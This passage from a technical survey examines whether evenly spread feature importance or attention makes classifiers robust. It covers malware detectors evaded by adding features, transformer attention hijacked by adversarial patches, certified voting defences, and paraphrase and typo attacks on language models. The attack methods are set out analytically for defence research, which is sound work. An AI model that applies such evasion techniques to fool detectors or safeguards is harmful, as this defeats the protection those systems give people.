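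Even weights also make it harder to reuse an attack. Against the ordinary SVM, the simulated attacker added the same system call, one that reads the text of an SMS message, in about nine cases out of ten. An attacker who knows about that change can use it on almost any malicious app, much as the attacker in an earlier example built a dictionary of word substitutions that worked on most film reviews. Against the Sec-SVM, the most frequent change was to remove a call that looks up the phone's network operator, in only about four cases out of ten.

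Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that the protection fails when the attacker can make many changes. At that point the malware's list of features looks almost the same as a harmless app's, and no classifier that uses only this list can tell them apart. They also cite a theoretical result that links the cap to protection against changes to a few features, whereas an ordinary SVM's training corresponds to protection against small changes to all the features at once.

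### Measuring evenness in individual apps

The Sec-SVM study compared the weights of whole classifiers. Melis and colleagues asked whether the attributions for a single app show how hard that app is to disguise. If so, a designer could compare detectors without running thousands of attacks, because an attribution may take only one gradient calculation. Their evenness measures, E1 and E2, appear in the earlier examples.

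They trained five classifiers on each of two collections of Android apps. Drebin's own collection has 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012, and Tesseract has 116,993 harmless and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. The classifiers were an ordinary linear SVM, the Sec-SVM, logistic regression, ridge regression and a non-linear SVM (SVM-RBF). The first four are linear and differ mainly in how they penalise errors and large weights.

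The simulated attacker knew everything about the classifier and could only add features. On both collections, the Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the others before the attack, but the attacker had to add more than 20 features on average to fool it.

The paper compares two malicious apps in detail, one from the FakeInstaller family, which sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, and one from the Plankton family. The table shows the results for two of the classifiers. The second-to-last column is one divided by the largest share, which is how many features there would be if every feature had a share of that size. The last column is the smallest number of added features that made the classifier classify the app as harmless.

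| App and classifier | E1 | E2 | Largest share | 1 ÷ largest share | Features added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeInstaller, SVM-RBF | 46.24% | 22.47% | 10.35% | 9.7 | 6 |
| FakeInstaller, Sec-SVM | 73.04% | 66.24% | 3.51% | 28 | 31 |
| Plankton, SVM-RBF | 60.74% | 25.84% | 1.89% | 53 | 31 |
| Plankton, Sec-SVM | 63.14% | 52.70% | 0.93% | 108 | 39 |

The FakeInstaller app fits the theory very well. The SVM-RBF's ten most important features had shares between 3.49 and 10.35 per cent, and the attacker needed six additions. The Sec-SVM's top ten had almost equal shares, between 3.39 and 3.51 per cent, and the attacker needed 31.

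Evenness is a less reliable guide to how hard an attack is when comparing different apps. The Sec-SVM's attributions were more even for FakeInstaller than for Plankton, yet Plankton needed more additions. With the SVM-RBF, E2 was only slightly higher for Plankton than for FakeInstaller (25.84 against 22.47 per cent), but Plankton needed 31 additions and FakeInstaller needed 6.

The number of features probably explains much of this. Dividing the count in the fifth column by E2 gives about 43 contributing features in the FakeInstaller app and about 204 in the Plankton app. Evenness does not reflect this difference. Ranking the four cases by the fifth-column count fits the number of additions, while ranking them by E1 or E2 does not. Four cases are too few to settle this, but the pattern agrees with the earlier argument that an effective number is the better guide when an attacker can change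 a fixed number of inputs.

### Evenness and robustness across many apps

For the broader test, Melis and colleagues gave every malicious app a robustness score. They attacked the app with different numbers of added features, calculated the classifier's loss ℓ each time, and averaged e^(−ℓ) over the attacks. The score is close to 1 if the classifier remains confident that the app is malicious and close to 0 if it becomes confident that the app is benign. The table shows the correlation between this score and evenness, with attributions calculated as gradient times input. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.

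| Classifier | Drebin, E1 | Drebin, E2 | Tesseract, E1 | Tesseract, E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| SVM-RBF | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

All the correlations are positive, and most are fairly strong on the older Drebin collection. On Tesseract they are weaker for every linear classifier. Ridge regression shows almost no relationship there, since a correlation of 0.10 means evenness accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in robustness. The p-values on Tesseract are all below 0.01 according to the paper's text, but those for ridge regression are listed only as below 0.1 in its table.

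Integrated gradients gave identical results for the linear classifiers, where the two methods are equivalent, and similar results for the SVM-RBF. Plain gradients were unreliable. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every app, so its evenness never varies and can't correlate with robustness. For the SVM-RBF, the correlation between robustness and E1 was 0.04 on Drebin and −0.78 on Tesseract, the newer collection, where decisions with more even gradients tended to be less robust.

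The researchers also compared evenness with each classifier's average detection rate under attacks that added between 1 and 50 features. The relationship was again significant in most cases for gradient times input and integrated gradients, but weak for plain gradients.

### What could explain the correlation

This experiment doesn't show that evenly spread attributions make an app harder to disguise. The attacker only added features, while gradient times input gives importance only to features the app already has, so the attributions leave out the features the attacker used.

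Suppose, for example, that a linear classifier has b equal to zero and that the attacker can add any number of harmless-looking features, each of which lowers the score by 1. The attacker needs five additions to disguise an app that gets a score of 4.5 from a single suspicious feature, and also needs five for an app that gets 4.5 from nine features worth 0.5 each. The two apps are equally hard to disguise, although the first has the most concentrated profile possible and the second has a perfectly even one.

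In this example, the number of additions needed depends on the starting score. An app with a score of 2.5 needs three, however its score is made up. The correlations for the linear classifiers must therefore arise largely because apps with more even attributions also tend to have higher scores, or because they already contain some of the features the attacker would like to add. An app with many suspicious features could easily have a high score and an even profile. Correlations for apps with equal scores would show how much evenness adds, but Melis and colleagues don't report them.

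The differences between classifiers may have another explanation. The Sec-SVM's limits apply to all features, both those in the app and those the attacker might add, so they make the attributions more even and also weaken each addition. Evenness and robustness could therefore rise together because the limits cause both. If so, evenness is still a useful sign of a robust detector, but a method that made the attributions look more even without limiting the effect of new features wouldn't help against this attacker.

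If an attacker instead removes features, the attributions describe exactly what there is to remove. An even profile then directly forces the attacker to make more changes, as in profiles A and B.

Melis and colleagues suggest investigating further by penalising uneven attributions during training. Comparing otherwise identical classifiers trained with and without this penalty would test causation more directly than correlations between apps can. The researchers also point out that their measures apply to attacks that change a few yes-or-no features. A token in a transformer is not a feature of this kind, since its effect can depend on all the other tokens.

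### Image transformers that attend to the same few patches

In *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) tried to make attention more even in image models. For an image of 196 patches, the weights of one attention head form a 196-by-196 table, and each row shows how one position divides its attention. In several transformers, nearly all the rows concentrated on the same few patches, a pattern the researchers call token overfocusing. Adding random noise to an image could make the model switch to an entirely different set of patches.

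Some of the favoured patches may be attention sinks, which can attract a lot of attention without contributing much to the answer. But if the attention carries useful information, a model that always gets it from the same few patches will perform worse when those patches are damaged.

The researchers made two changes to the models. The first is a pooling module, placed before the attention heads, that lets each patch collect information from the patches around it. The module calculates several versions of the patch's vector. One is the original vector, and the others are averages over patches that lie further and further apart. A small network then decides how to mix the versions for this particular patch:

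new vector_i = Σ_d α_id × version_id

Here α_id is the weight of version d for patch i. A patch in the middle of a plain background can take in more of its surroundings, while one that already contains the important detail can stay nearly unchanged. This makes information from an important patch available in several places.

The other change is a diversity loss, an extra penalty during training when all the rows of the attention table look alike. Let A_i be row i after setting all the small weights to zero, and let Ā be the average of the N rows. For each layer, the penalty is

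L = (1/N) Σ_i cos(A_i, Ā)

The penalty is largest when every row has the same pattern. Without a cut-off for small weights, the many tiny weights would make quite different rows look similar. The best cut-off was twice the weight each patch would get if attention were perfectly even, which is about 1 per cent with 196 patches.

The table shows results for FAN-B-Hybrid, a transformer that was already among the most robust. Accuracy is the share of ordinary ImageNet photographs the model classified correctly. The corruption error summarises mistakes on photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, and lower is better.

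| Model | Accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.9% | 46.1 |
| Same 3 × 3 averaging for every patch | 83.6% | 45.6 |
| Pooling module | 84.3% | 44.9 |
| Diversity loss | 84.0% | 44.4 |
| Pooling module and diversity loss | 84.3% | 43.7 |

Together, the changes reduced the corruption error from 46.1 to 43.7 and raised accuracy from 83.9 to 84.3 per cent. On three other transformers, the corruption error fell by 1.9 to 2.5 points and accuracy rose by about half a percentage point. The transformers therefore became more robust to corruption without losing ordinary accuracy, whereas the Sec-SVM lost a little accuracy in becoming more robust.

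### Whether more even attention caused the improvement

Averaging neighbouring patches removes some random noise, whether or not it also makes attention more even. The improvement was indeed largest for noise. With both changes, the error on images with Gaussian noise fell from 40.1 to 33.9, while the error on out-of-focus images hardly changed and the error on images with elastic distortion rose slightly. But smoothing can't be the whole explanation, because the diversity loss doesn't average any patches, and on its own it reduced the error for Gaussian noise to 35.6.

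Guo and colleagues also tried the pooling module in different layers. It reduced the corruption error by 0.4 in the first 30 per cent of the layers, where they found little overfocusing, and by 1.1 in the remaining 70 per cent. They take this as evidence that the module helps most where overfocusing is severe. But the second group has more than twice as many layers, and the improvement per layer was only slightly larger, so this is weak evidence for their explanation.

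The diversity loss requires only that the rows differ, so any single row can still be uneven. After training with it, many positions attended mostly to themselves, which highly concentrates attention within each row but spreads the total over all the patches. Different heads also attended to more varied patches, and the average similarity between heads in the same layer fell from 0.63 to 0.27. This resembles the small text classifiers in which replacing the top token stopped working once there were enough heads and layers. Guo and colleagues didn't measure whether the model's answers depended on more patches than before.

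Corruption also differs from an attack because noise and fog affect an image regardless of which parts the model relies on, whereas an attacker looks for the change that does the most harm. In the earlier tests on film reviews, BERT usually withstood dozens of random synonyms but not four or five carefully chosen ones. A model with more even attention could therefore do better on foggy photographs and still be just as easy to fool on purpose.

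The paper's main experiments don't include an attacker who alters images to fool the model. The closest is a test on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs selected because an earlier classifier got them wrong. Accuracy there rose from 39.6 to 42.3 per cent. Nobody adapted these photographs to the new model, so the result doesn't show how it would perform against an attacker who could.

### Voting over small random subsets

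Some defences come with a proof that no attack within a given budget can succeed. One type runs a classifier on many small random subsets of a text's tokens and outputs the category it predicts most often. An attacker who replaces a token can influence only the predictions for subsets that include that token.

Suppose a text has n tokens, each vote uses k of them, and the attacker replaces r. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. Of these subsets, C(n − r, k) contain none of the replaced tokens, and their votes can't change. The chance that a random subset contains at least one replaced token is therefore

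Δ = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

With n = 100, k = 5 and r = 5, about 77 per cent of the subsets avoid all the replaced tokens, so Δ is about 0.23. In the worst case, all the affected subsets originally voted for the correct category and now vote for the wrong one. With two categories, the correct one still wins if it originally had more than 0.5 + Δ of the votes, or about 73 per cent.

This example has about 75 million possible subsets, so the defender has to estimate the vote from a random sample and allow for a small statistical error.

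Subset size makes a great difference. The following figures are for a 100-token text in which the attacker replaces five tokens.

| Tokens in each subset | Chance of including a replaced token | Vote share required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 55% |
| 5 | 23% | 73% |
| 10 | 42% | 92% |
| 12 | 48% | 98% |
| 13 | 51% | no guarantee possible |

Larger subsets give the classifier more text to use, but they also let each replaced token influence more votes. With 13 tokens in each subset, even a unanimous vote guarantees nothing. If each subset contained half of the text, replacing a single token could affect half of the votes, so there would be no guarantee either. A model that still answers correctly with a random half of its input missing is therefore far from meeting the conditions for this kind of proof.

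### Why the evidence has to be almost everywhere

The correct category can win 73 per cent of the votes only if the model chooses it for most groups of five tokens. Suppose only one of a text's 100 words reveals the correct category. That word appears in 5 per cent of the groups. The other groups contain no evidence of the category, and if the model misclassifies them, the defence fails even without an attack.

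If several words are each sufficient, the evidence has to be highly redundant before the correct category's share exceeds 73 per cent. The text needs 23 such words if subsets without evidence vote for the wrong category, and 12 if those subsets split evenly between the two categories.

Even importance alone isn't enough for voting over small subsets to work well. When a decision needs two particular words together, as with "not bad", the two words are equally important, but only about 0.2 per cent of the subsets contain both. When a decision needs four particular numbers, as a maths problem might, only about one subset in 800,000 contains them all. Voting over small subsets suits tasks such as judging the sentiment of a long review much better than tasks that depend on every detail.

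A large majority can also occur without widespread evidence. If a classifier answers "positive" whenever it sees no evidence either way, "positive" would get a large majority even on positive reviews with very little praise. The proof would be valid for those reviews, but the classifier would make many mistakes on negative ones.

Unlike the correlation in the malware study, the proof establishes what protects the decision. It also covers words that the attacker adds, which an even profile does not guard against. A single new word with a contribution of −7 was enough to defeat profile B. In the voting scheme, a new word has no influence on subsets that don't include it, however strongly it favours the wrong category. The defence limits the influence of every token, including those the attacker adds, much as the Sec-SVM limits the weight of every feature.

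### A guarantee that doesn't need even importance

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses a similar vote but randomly replaces words instead of leaving them out. For each vote, it swaps every word for a random member of its own set of up to 100 related words, then classifies the result. If an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the new word's set shares many members with the old one's, so the random versions of the text stay largely the same.

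Let q_i be the share of related words that the original word and its synonym have in common, taking the synonym with the smallest overlap. If the attacker changes r words, no category's share of the vote can move by more than

1 − q_1 × q_2 × … × q_r

Here q_1 to q_r belong to the r words with the smallest overlaps. If three words each have an overlap of 95 per cent, the limit is about 14 percentage points. With two categories, the correct one is then safe if it has more than 64 per cent of the vote.

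Some words have so few related words that they all share one set of replacements, so swapping one for another doesn't affect the vote. This lets the method give useful guarantees even when the attacker may replace every word in a review. On IMDB film reviews, TextFooler reduced an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy from 91 to 20.1 per cent. With the random replacements, Ye and colleagues could guarantee correct answers on 87.35 per cent of the reviews. The guarantee covers only synonyms on a fixed list, so an attacker who used other words could still succeed.

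Larger sets of related words hide the attacker's choice better, but they also lose more of the text's meaning. In tests with a simpler network, guaranteed accuracy was 65.6 per cent with sets of up to 20 words and 81.2 per cent with sets of up to 100. It fell to 65.1 per cent with 1,000 words, because the classifier was then right only 67.5 per cent of the time even without an attack.

This protection works whether importance is even or concentrated. The classifier could base its whole decision on the word "brilliant" and still be safe, as long as it treated all the related words the same way. A model can therefore limit what an attacker achieves with a few changes either by spreading the evidence or by making the permitted changes harmless.

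### Safety-trained language models

These studies tested malware filters, image transformers and BERT classifiers, which differ considerably from large language models that write open-ended responses and may refuse harmful requests. In a 2026 comparison of three safety-trained language models, the one whose safety-related attention was spread over more layers resisted attacks best. However, that result is about spread across layers rather than tokens, and the models also differ in other ways.

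## Attacks that even importance does not stop

Spreading importance evenly across tokens protects a decision because changing any one token removes only a small part of the score. That doesn't help much if the attacker can slightly weaken every token's contribution, or add a new token that outweighs all the others.

### Sparse and dense attacks

A sparse attack changes a few features by a large amount, while a dense attack makes small changes to many. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* that the choice depends on what the attacker wants to preserve. A spammer wants to alter as few words as possible, but someone altering a photograph may prefer a slight blur to a few conspicuous pixels.

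For a linear classifier with weights w_i, changing k features by up to c moves the score by at most c times the sum of the k largest weights (ignoring their signs), as in the malware filters. Changing all n features by up to e moves it by at most

e × (|w_1| + … + |w_n|)

Suppose there are 100 features and the squares of the weights add up to 1. (An ordinary SVM keeps this sum of squares small during training.)

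| | One weight of 1, the rest zero | 100 weights of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all weights | 1 | 10 |
| Effect of changing one feature by 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Effect of changing every feature by 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

For a fixed sum of squares, the sum of the weights is largest when they are all equal. Even weights therefore protect best against one large change and worst against many small ones. They also lose their advantage against large changes if the attacker can make enough of them. Changing 20 features by 1 moves the even classifier's score by 2, but the concentrated classifier's score still moves by only 1.

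As with the malware filters, these effects matter only relative to the margin. If all 100 features support the answer equally strongly, the even classifier's score is also ten times higher, so the dense attack removes the same share of both classifiers' scores. Spreading weight evenly becomes a disadvantage when many of the features are weak evidence.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) studies an artificial task that shows this. One strong feature is +1 or −1 and usually matches the correct label. Many weak features point only slightly towards the correct label and vary a lot at random. If each of 10,000 weak features averages 0.03 in the right direction with a standard deviation of 1, their sum averages 300 with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that adds them up is right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

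Shifting every feature by 0.06 in the wrong direction turns the average sum from 300 to −300, so this classifier is nearly always wrong. The same shift barely affects a classifier that uses only the strong feature, because that feature falls only from 1 to 0.94. But an attacker who changes just one feature by 2 can flip the strong feature, whereas changing a weak one by 2 moves the sum by less than 1 per cent.

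Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can resist both attacks on this task. Any classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50 per cent, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The conflict was milder on real images, where training one model against several kinds of change usually added 5 to 10 per cent to the error rate, compared with training a separate model for each.

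### Why training against dense attacks makes attributions sparser

In adversarial training, the model learns from examples that an attack has altered. For linear SVMs, Demontis and colleagues draw on earlier proofs that training against the worst allowed change is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights, where the right penalty depends on the attack.

| What the budget limits | What training penalises | Resulting weights |
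|---|---|---|
| Total change, added up over all features | The largest weight | Even |
| Straight-line distance from the original | The length of the weight vector | Neither very even nor mostly zero |
| Change to each separate feature | The sum of all weights | Many are zero |

The first budget suits sparse attacks, and the other two suit dense ones. When a simulated attacker made sparse changes to spam and malicious PDF files, the SVM with a penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly. In an example with a handwritten digit, the ordinary SVM withstood a dense attack better.

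Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, studied the third case. Let y be the correct label, +1 or −1, and let g be a loss that never falls as its argument rises. If an attacker can change every feature by up to ε, the worst-case loss is

g(ε Σ|w_i| − y Σ w_i x_i)

The first term is the effect of a dense attack, so training favors a small sum of weights. The researchers proved that each training step tends to shrink the weights of features whose average support for the correct label is less than ε. In Tramèr and Boneh's task, the weak features' average support is 0.03. With ε at 0.06, training would push their weights towards zero, and the model would rely mainly on the strong feature.

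Chalasani and colleagues then trained image networks and logistic regression models this way and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the models' integrated gradients were. For comparison, they trained other models on unaltered data with a penalty on the sum of the weights.

| Data | Model | Rise in Gini, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Rise in Gini, weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
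| MNIST (digits) | Convolutional | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Convolutional | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Convolutional | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 |
| Mushroom | Logistic regression | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 |
| Spambase | Logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 |

For logistic regression, the penalty concentrated the attributions about as much as adversarial training did, as expected from the formula. It had much less effect on the image networks, so small weights can't be the whole explanation there. The proof covers only one-layer models, and none of the models tested was a transformer.

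*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern for models that predict the progress of diabetes from ten measurements. Training against small changes to every measurement gave nearly the same sparse weights as LASSO.

These results are compatible with the malware study, in which detectors with more even weights were harder to fool, because the attacks were different. The malware attacker added as few features as possible, which is a sparse attack, so even weights helped the detector. When an attacker instead makes a tiny change to every pixel, an image classifier is harder to fool if it ignores thousands of weakly informative pixels. Chalasani and colleagues didn't test whether their models became easier to fool with a few large changes, though the theory suggests they might.

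### Weakening every word

The ten-word profiles A and B both start with a score of 10, and their labels flip when the score falls below 3. That takes two cancelled words in A and eight in B. If a rewrite weakens every word's contribution by 75 per cent, perhaps by turning enthusiastic praise into understatement, both scores fall to 2.5 and both labels flip.

How importance is spread across tokens makes no difference here, because removing the same share of every contribution removes that share of the total. Weakening every contribution by more than 70 per cent flips the prediction for both texts. Only a wider margin relative to the score would help.

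Spreading importance evenly does help if a rewrite affects words at random. Suppose it cancels each word's contribution with probability one half, independently of the others. The average score is then 5 for both texts. B flips only if fewer than three words survive, which happens about 5 per cent of the time. A flips about 34 per cent of the time, mostly because losing the word worth 6 is often enough to flip it. Losses tend to average out over many words when they are independent, but not when they all push the same way.

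### Paraphrases and typing errors

Paraphrase is the closest real counterpart in text, since it can change nearly every token and keep the meaning. Small changes to spelling or layout can do this too. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for making such changes, explains that typing errors split common words into unusual pieces, and that "Hello" and "hELLo" produce different tokens. The model therefore receives a different sequence, even though a reader sees the same text.

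Language models are still somewhat sensitive to these changes. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and altered spacing lowered accuracy by several points even for the largest models tested. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, had the largest drops, despite its high accuracy on the unaltered questions. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 percentage points, although some paraphrases turned wrong answers into right ones.

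*RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models are usually more consistent across paraphrases, though still not fully consistent. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared 34 models and found that paraphrasing changed their accuracy but largely preserved their ranking.

Not every test of reworded prompts finds an effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used one model to rewrite 285 prompts and kept the 262 rewrites that two other models accepted as equivalent. It detected no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour of the four models it tested, but cautions that other rewordings could still have an effect.

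Most of these rewrites were not attacks, since nobody chose them for their effect on the model. They resemble the random losses in the ten-word example more than the uniform weakening. An attacker would try many paraphrases and keep the most damaging one, which may be hard to recognise by its form. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), the paraphrases that made Qwen2.5-3B fail were about as long and as grammatically complex as the harmless ones.

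These studies show that small changes throughout a text can alter a language model's answer. None of them measured how evenly the models spread importance, so they don't show whether models that spread it more evenly would be more or less vulnerable to these changes.

### Small changes that misdirect attention

A dense attack on images can target the attention weights directly. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attacked transformers that detect objects in photographs, with full access to each model. They changed every pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, too little for people to see. They chose the changes only to disrupt attention at the positions that contained objects, without regard to the detector's output.

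In one version, the attack pushed the attention at those positions towards an even spread. Each object position then received nearly the same average of the whole image, instead of information relevant to that object. The standard detection score of the DETR-R50 detector fell from 42.1 to 0.97 out of 100. Random noise of the same size lowered it only to 39.9.

Another version aimed to keep the same attention weights but assign them to random positions, which leaves evenness unchanged. The detection score still fell to 2.58. The detector needs attention on the right positions, and a measure of evenness doesn't capture that. These results therefore don't show that spreading attention evenly is harmful in itself.

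The attack was weaker without access to the target. Changes made for DETR-R50 reduced a different detector's score from 49.2 to 12.19, while attacking that detector directly reduced it to 4.18.

### Adding a token that becomes important

A ranking attack targets a token that already matters. An attacker can instead insert a new token that becomes important. For example, inserting "online" made BERT classify business articles as technology news. Attention makes this possible because a new token with a high enough raw score takes weight from all the others.

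If an attention head gives all 196 patches of an image a raw score of zero, each patch gets about 0.5 per cent of the weight. If an attacker then replaces one patch and raises its score to 5.3, that patch gets half of the weight. At a score of 10, it gets 99 per cent. The head's original evenness makes this attack easier. If another patch already had a score of 10, the new patch with a score of 5.3 would get less than 1 per cent.

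Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Give Me Your Attention* that one patch can capture the attention of many positions at once. In trained image transformers, the queries from different positions often lie close together, while the keys form a separate group away from them. An attacker who moves one patch's key towards the queries raises that patch's raw attention score for most positions. Large values in the model's learned matrices make this easier by amplifying small differences between patches.

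Ordinary gradient-based attacks mostly miss this weakness. When the softmax is nearly saturated, the gradient through the attention weights is very small, so the attack treats those weights as almost fixed. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore added the raw attention scores to the attack's objective.

They placed one 16-by-16-pixel patch, which replaced one token, in the top left corner of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the models' accuracy with and without the attack's extra goal of attracting attention from the classification token.

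| Model | No patch | Ordinary patch attack | With attention goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, larger images | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, larger images | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 80.6% | 49.0% | not applicable |

The ordinary attack already caused most of the damage, so these figures alone don't prove that captured attention was the cause. The results for object detectors are more convincing. On one version of DETR, an ordinary patch attack reduced the detection score from 54.4 to 31.8, while an attack aimed only at attention in the first transformer layer reduced it to 2.1. The researchers left out objects that mostly overlapped the patch. On another version, the attention-only attack left the score at 29.5, so detectors differ greatly in vulnerability.

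### Where the attacker puts the patch

If the attack depended on finding an important token, its success should vary with the patch's position. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) tested this in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* by attacking every position in turn. The transformers were about equally easy to fool wherever the patch was, even when the main object was in the centre. Convolutional networks were most vulnerable to patches in the centre, even when the object was in a corner.

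Gu and colleagues also compared attacks to ordinary damage, such as noise or blur. They trained the transformer DeiT-small and the convolutional ResNet50 identically and recorded how often each attack or type of damage made a correct answer wrong.

| Change to the image | DeiT-small | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damage to 32 patches | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary damage to all 196 patches | 38.9% | 49.8% |
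| One adversarial patch | 61.5% | 30.6% |
| Two adversarial patches | 95.4% | 59.3% |

The transformer was the more robust model against ordinary damage because it gave less attention to damaged patches. But an attacker can design a patch to attract attention, and the model's ability to shift its attention then makes it more vulnerable. One such patch did more harm than ordinary damage to the whole image. A network that also divides images into patches but has no attention was about as hard to fool as ResNet50, which supports the explanation that attention causes this vulnerability.

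These results may not carry over to language models. An image attacker can give a patch almost any pixel values, while a text attacker has to choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Many language models also have an attention sink, a token that already has a high raw attention score, so a new token would need a high score too in order to draw much attention.

### Limiting how much attention a patch can take

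Gu and colleagues suggest dividing the raw scores by a number T greater than 1 before the softmax. In the earlier example, where one patch has a score of 10, setting T to 2 cuts that patch's share from 99 to 43 per cent. They report that this made transformers more robust to patches with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

The method makes attention more even, but it helps because it limits how much attention a patch can gain from a high raw score. The limit isn't absolute, since an attacker who could raise the score to 20 would again get 99 per cent of the attention. Training a model to vary its attention on ordinary images, as Guo and colleagues did, sets no such limit on a patch the model has never seen.

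A later defence, *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), instead looks for suspicious tokens. It compares the numbers in each token's vector with typical values from unaltered images, then applies randomly chosen transformations to the few tokens that differ most, usually between two and eight, to disrupt the attacker's pattern. With a 40-by-40-pixel patch, a ViT model's accuracy on ImageNet was 3.6 per cent without the defence and 78.8 per cent with it, compared with 80.5 per cent on unaltered images.

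The researchers also designed patches to look statistically normal and survive the transformations, which lowered accuracy by at most 15 per cent. The researchers didn't test the attack by Lovisotto and colleagues, whose patch is about a sixth of the size and fits inside one token. The single-patch results are promising, but the evidence for several patches is unreliable. The published results for two, three and four patches exactly repeat those for a different attack with a single patch, and one accuracy is listed as 100.3 per cent. The defence would also be poorly suited to a dense attack, which can alter every token slightly so that no small group stands out.
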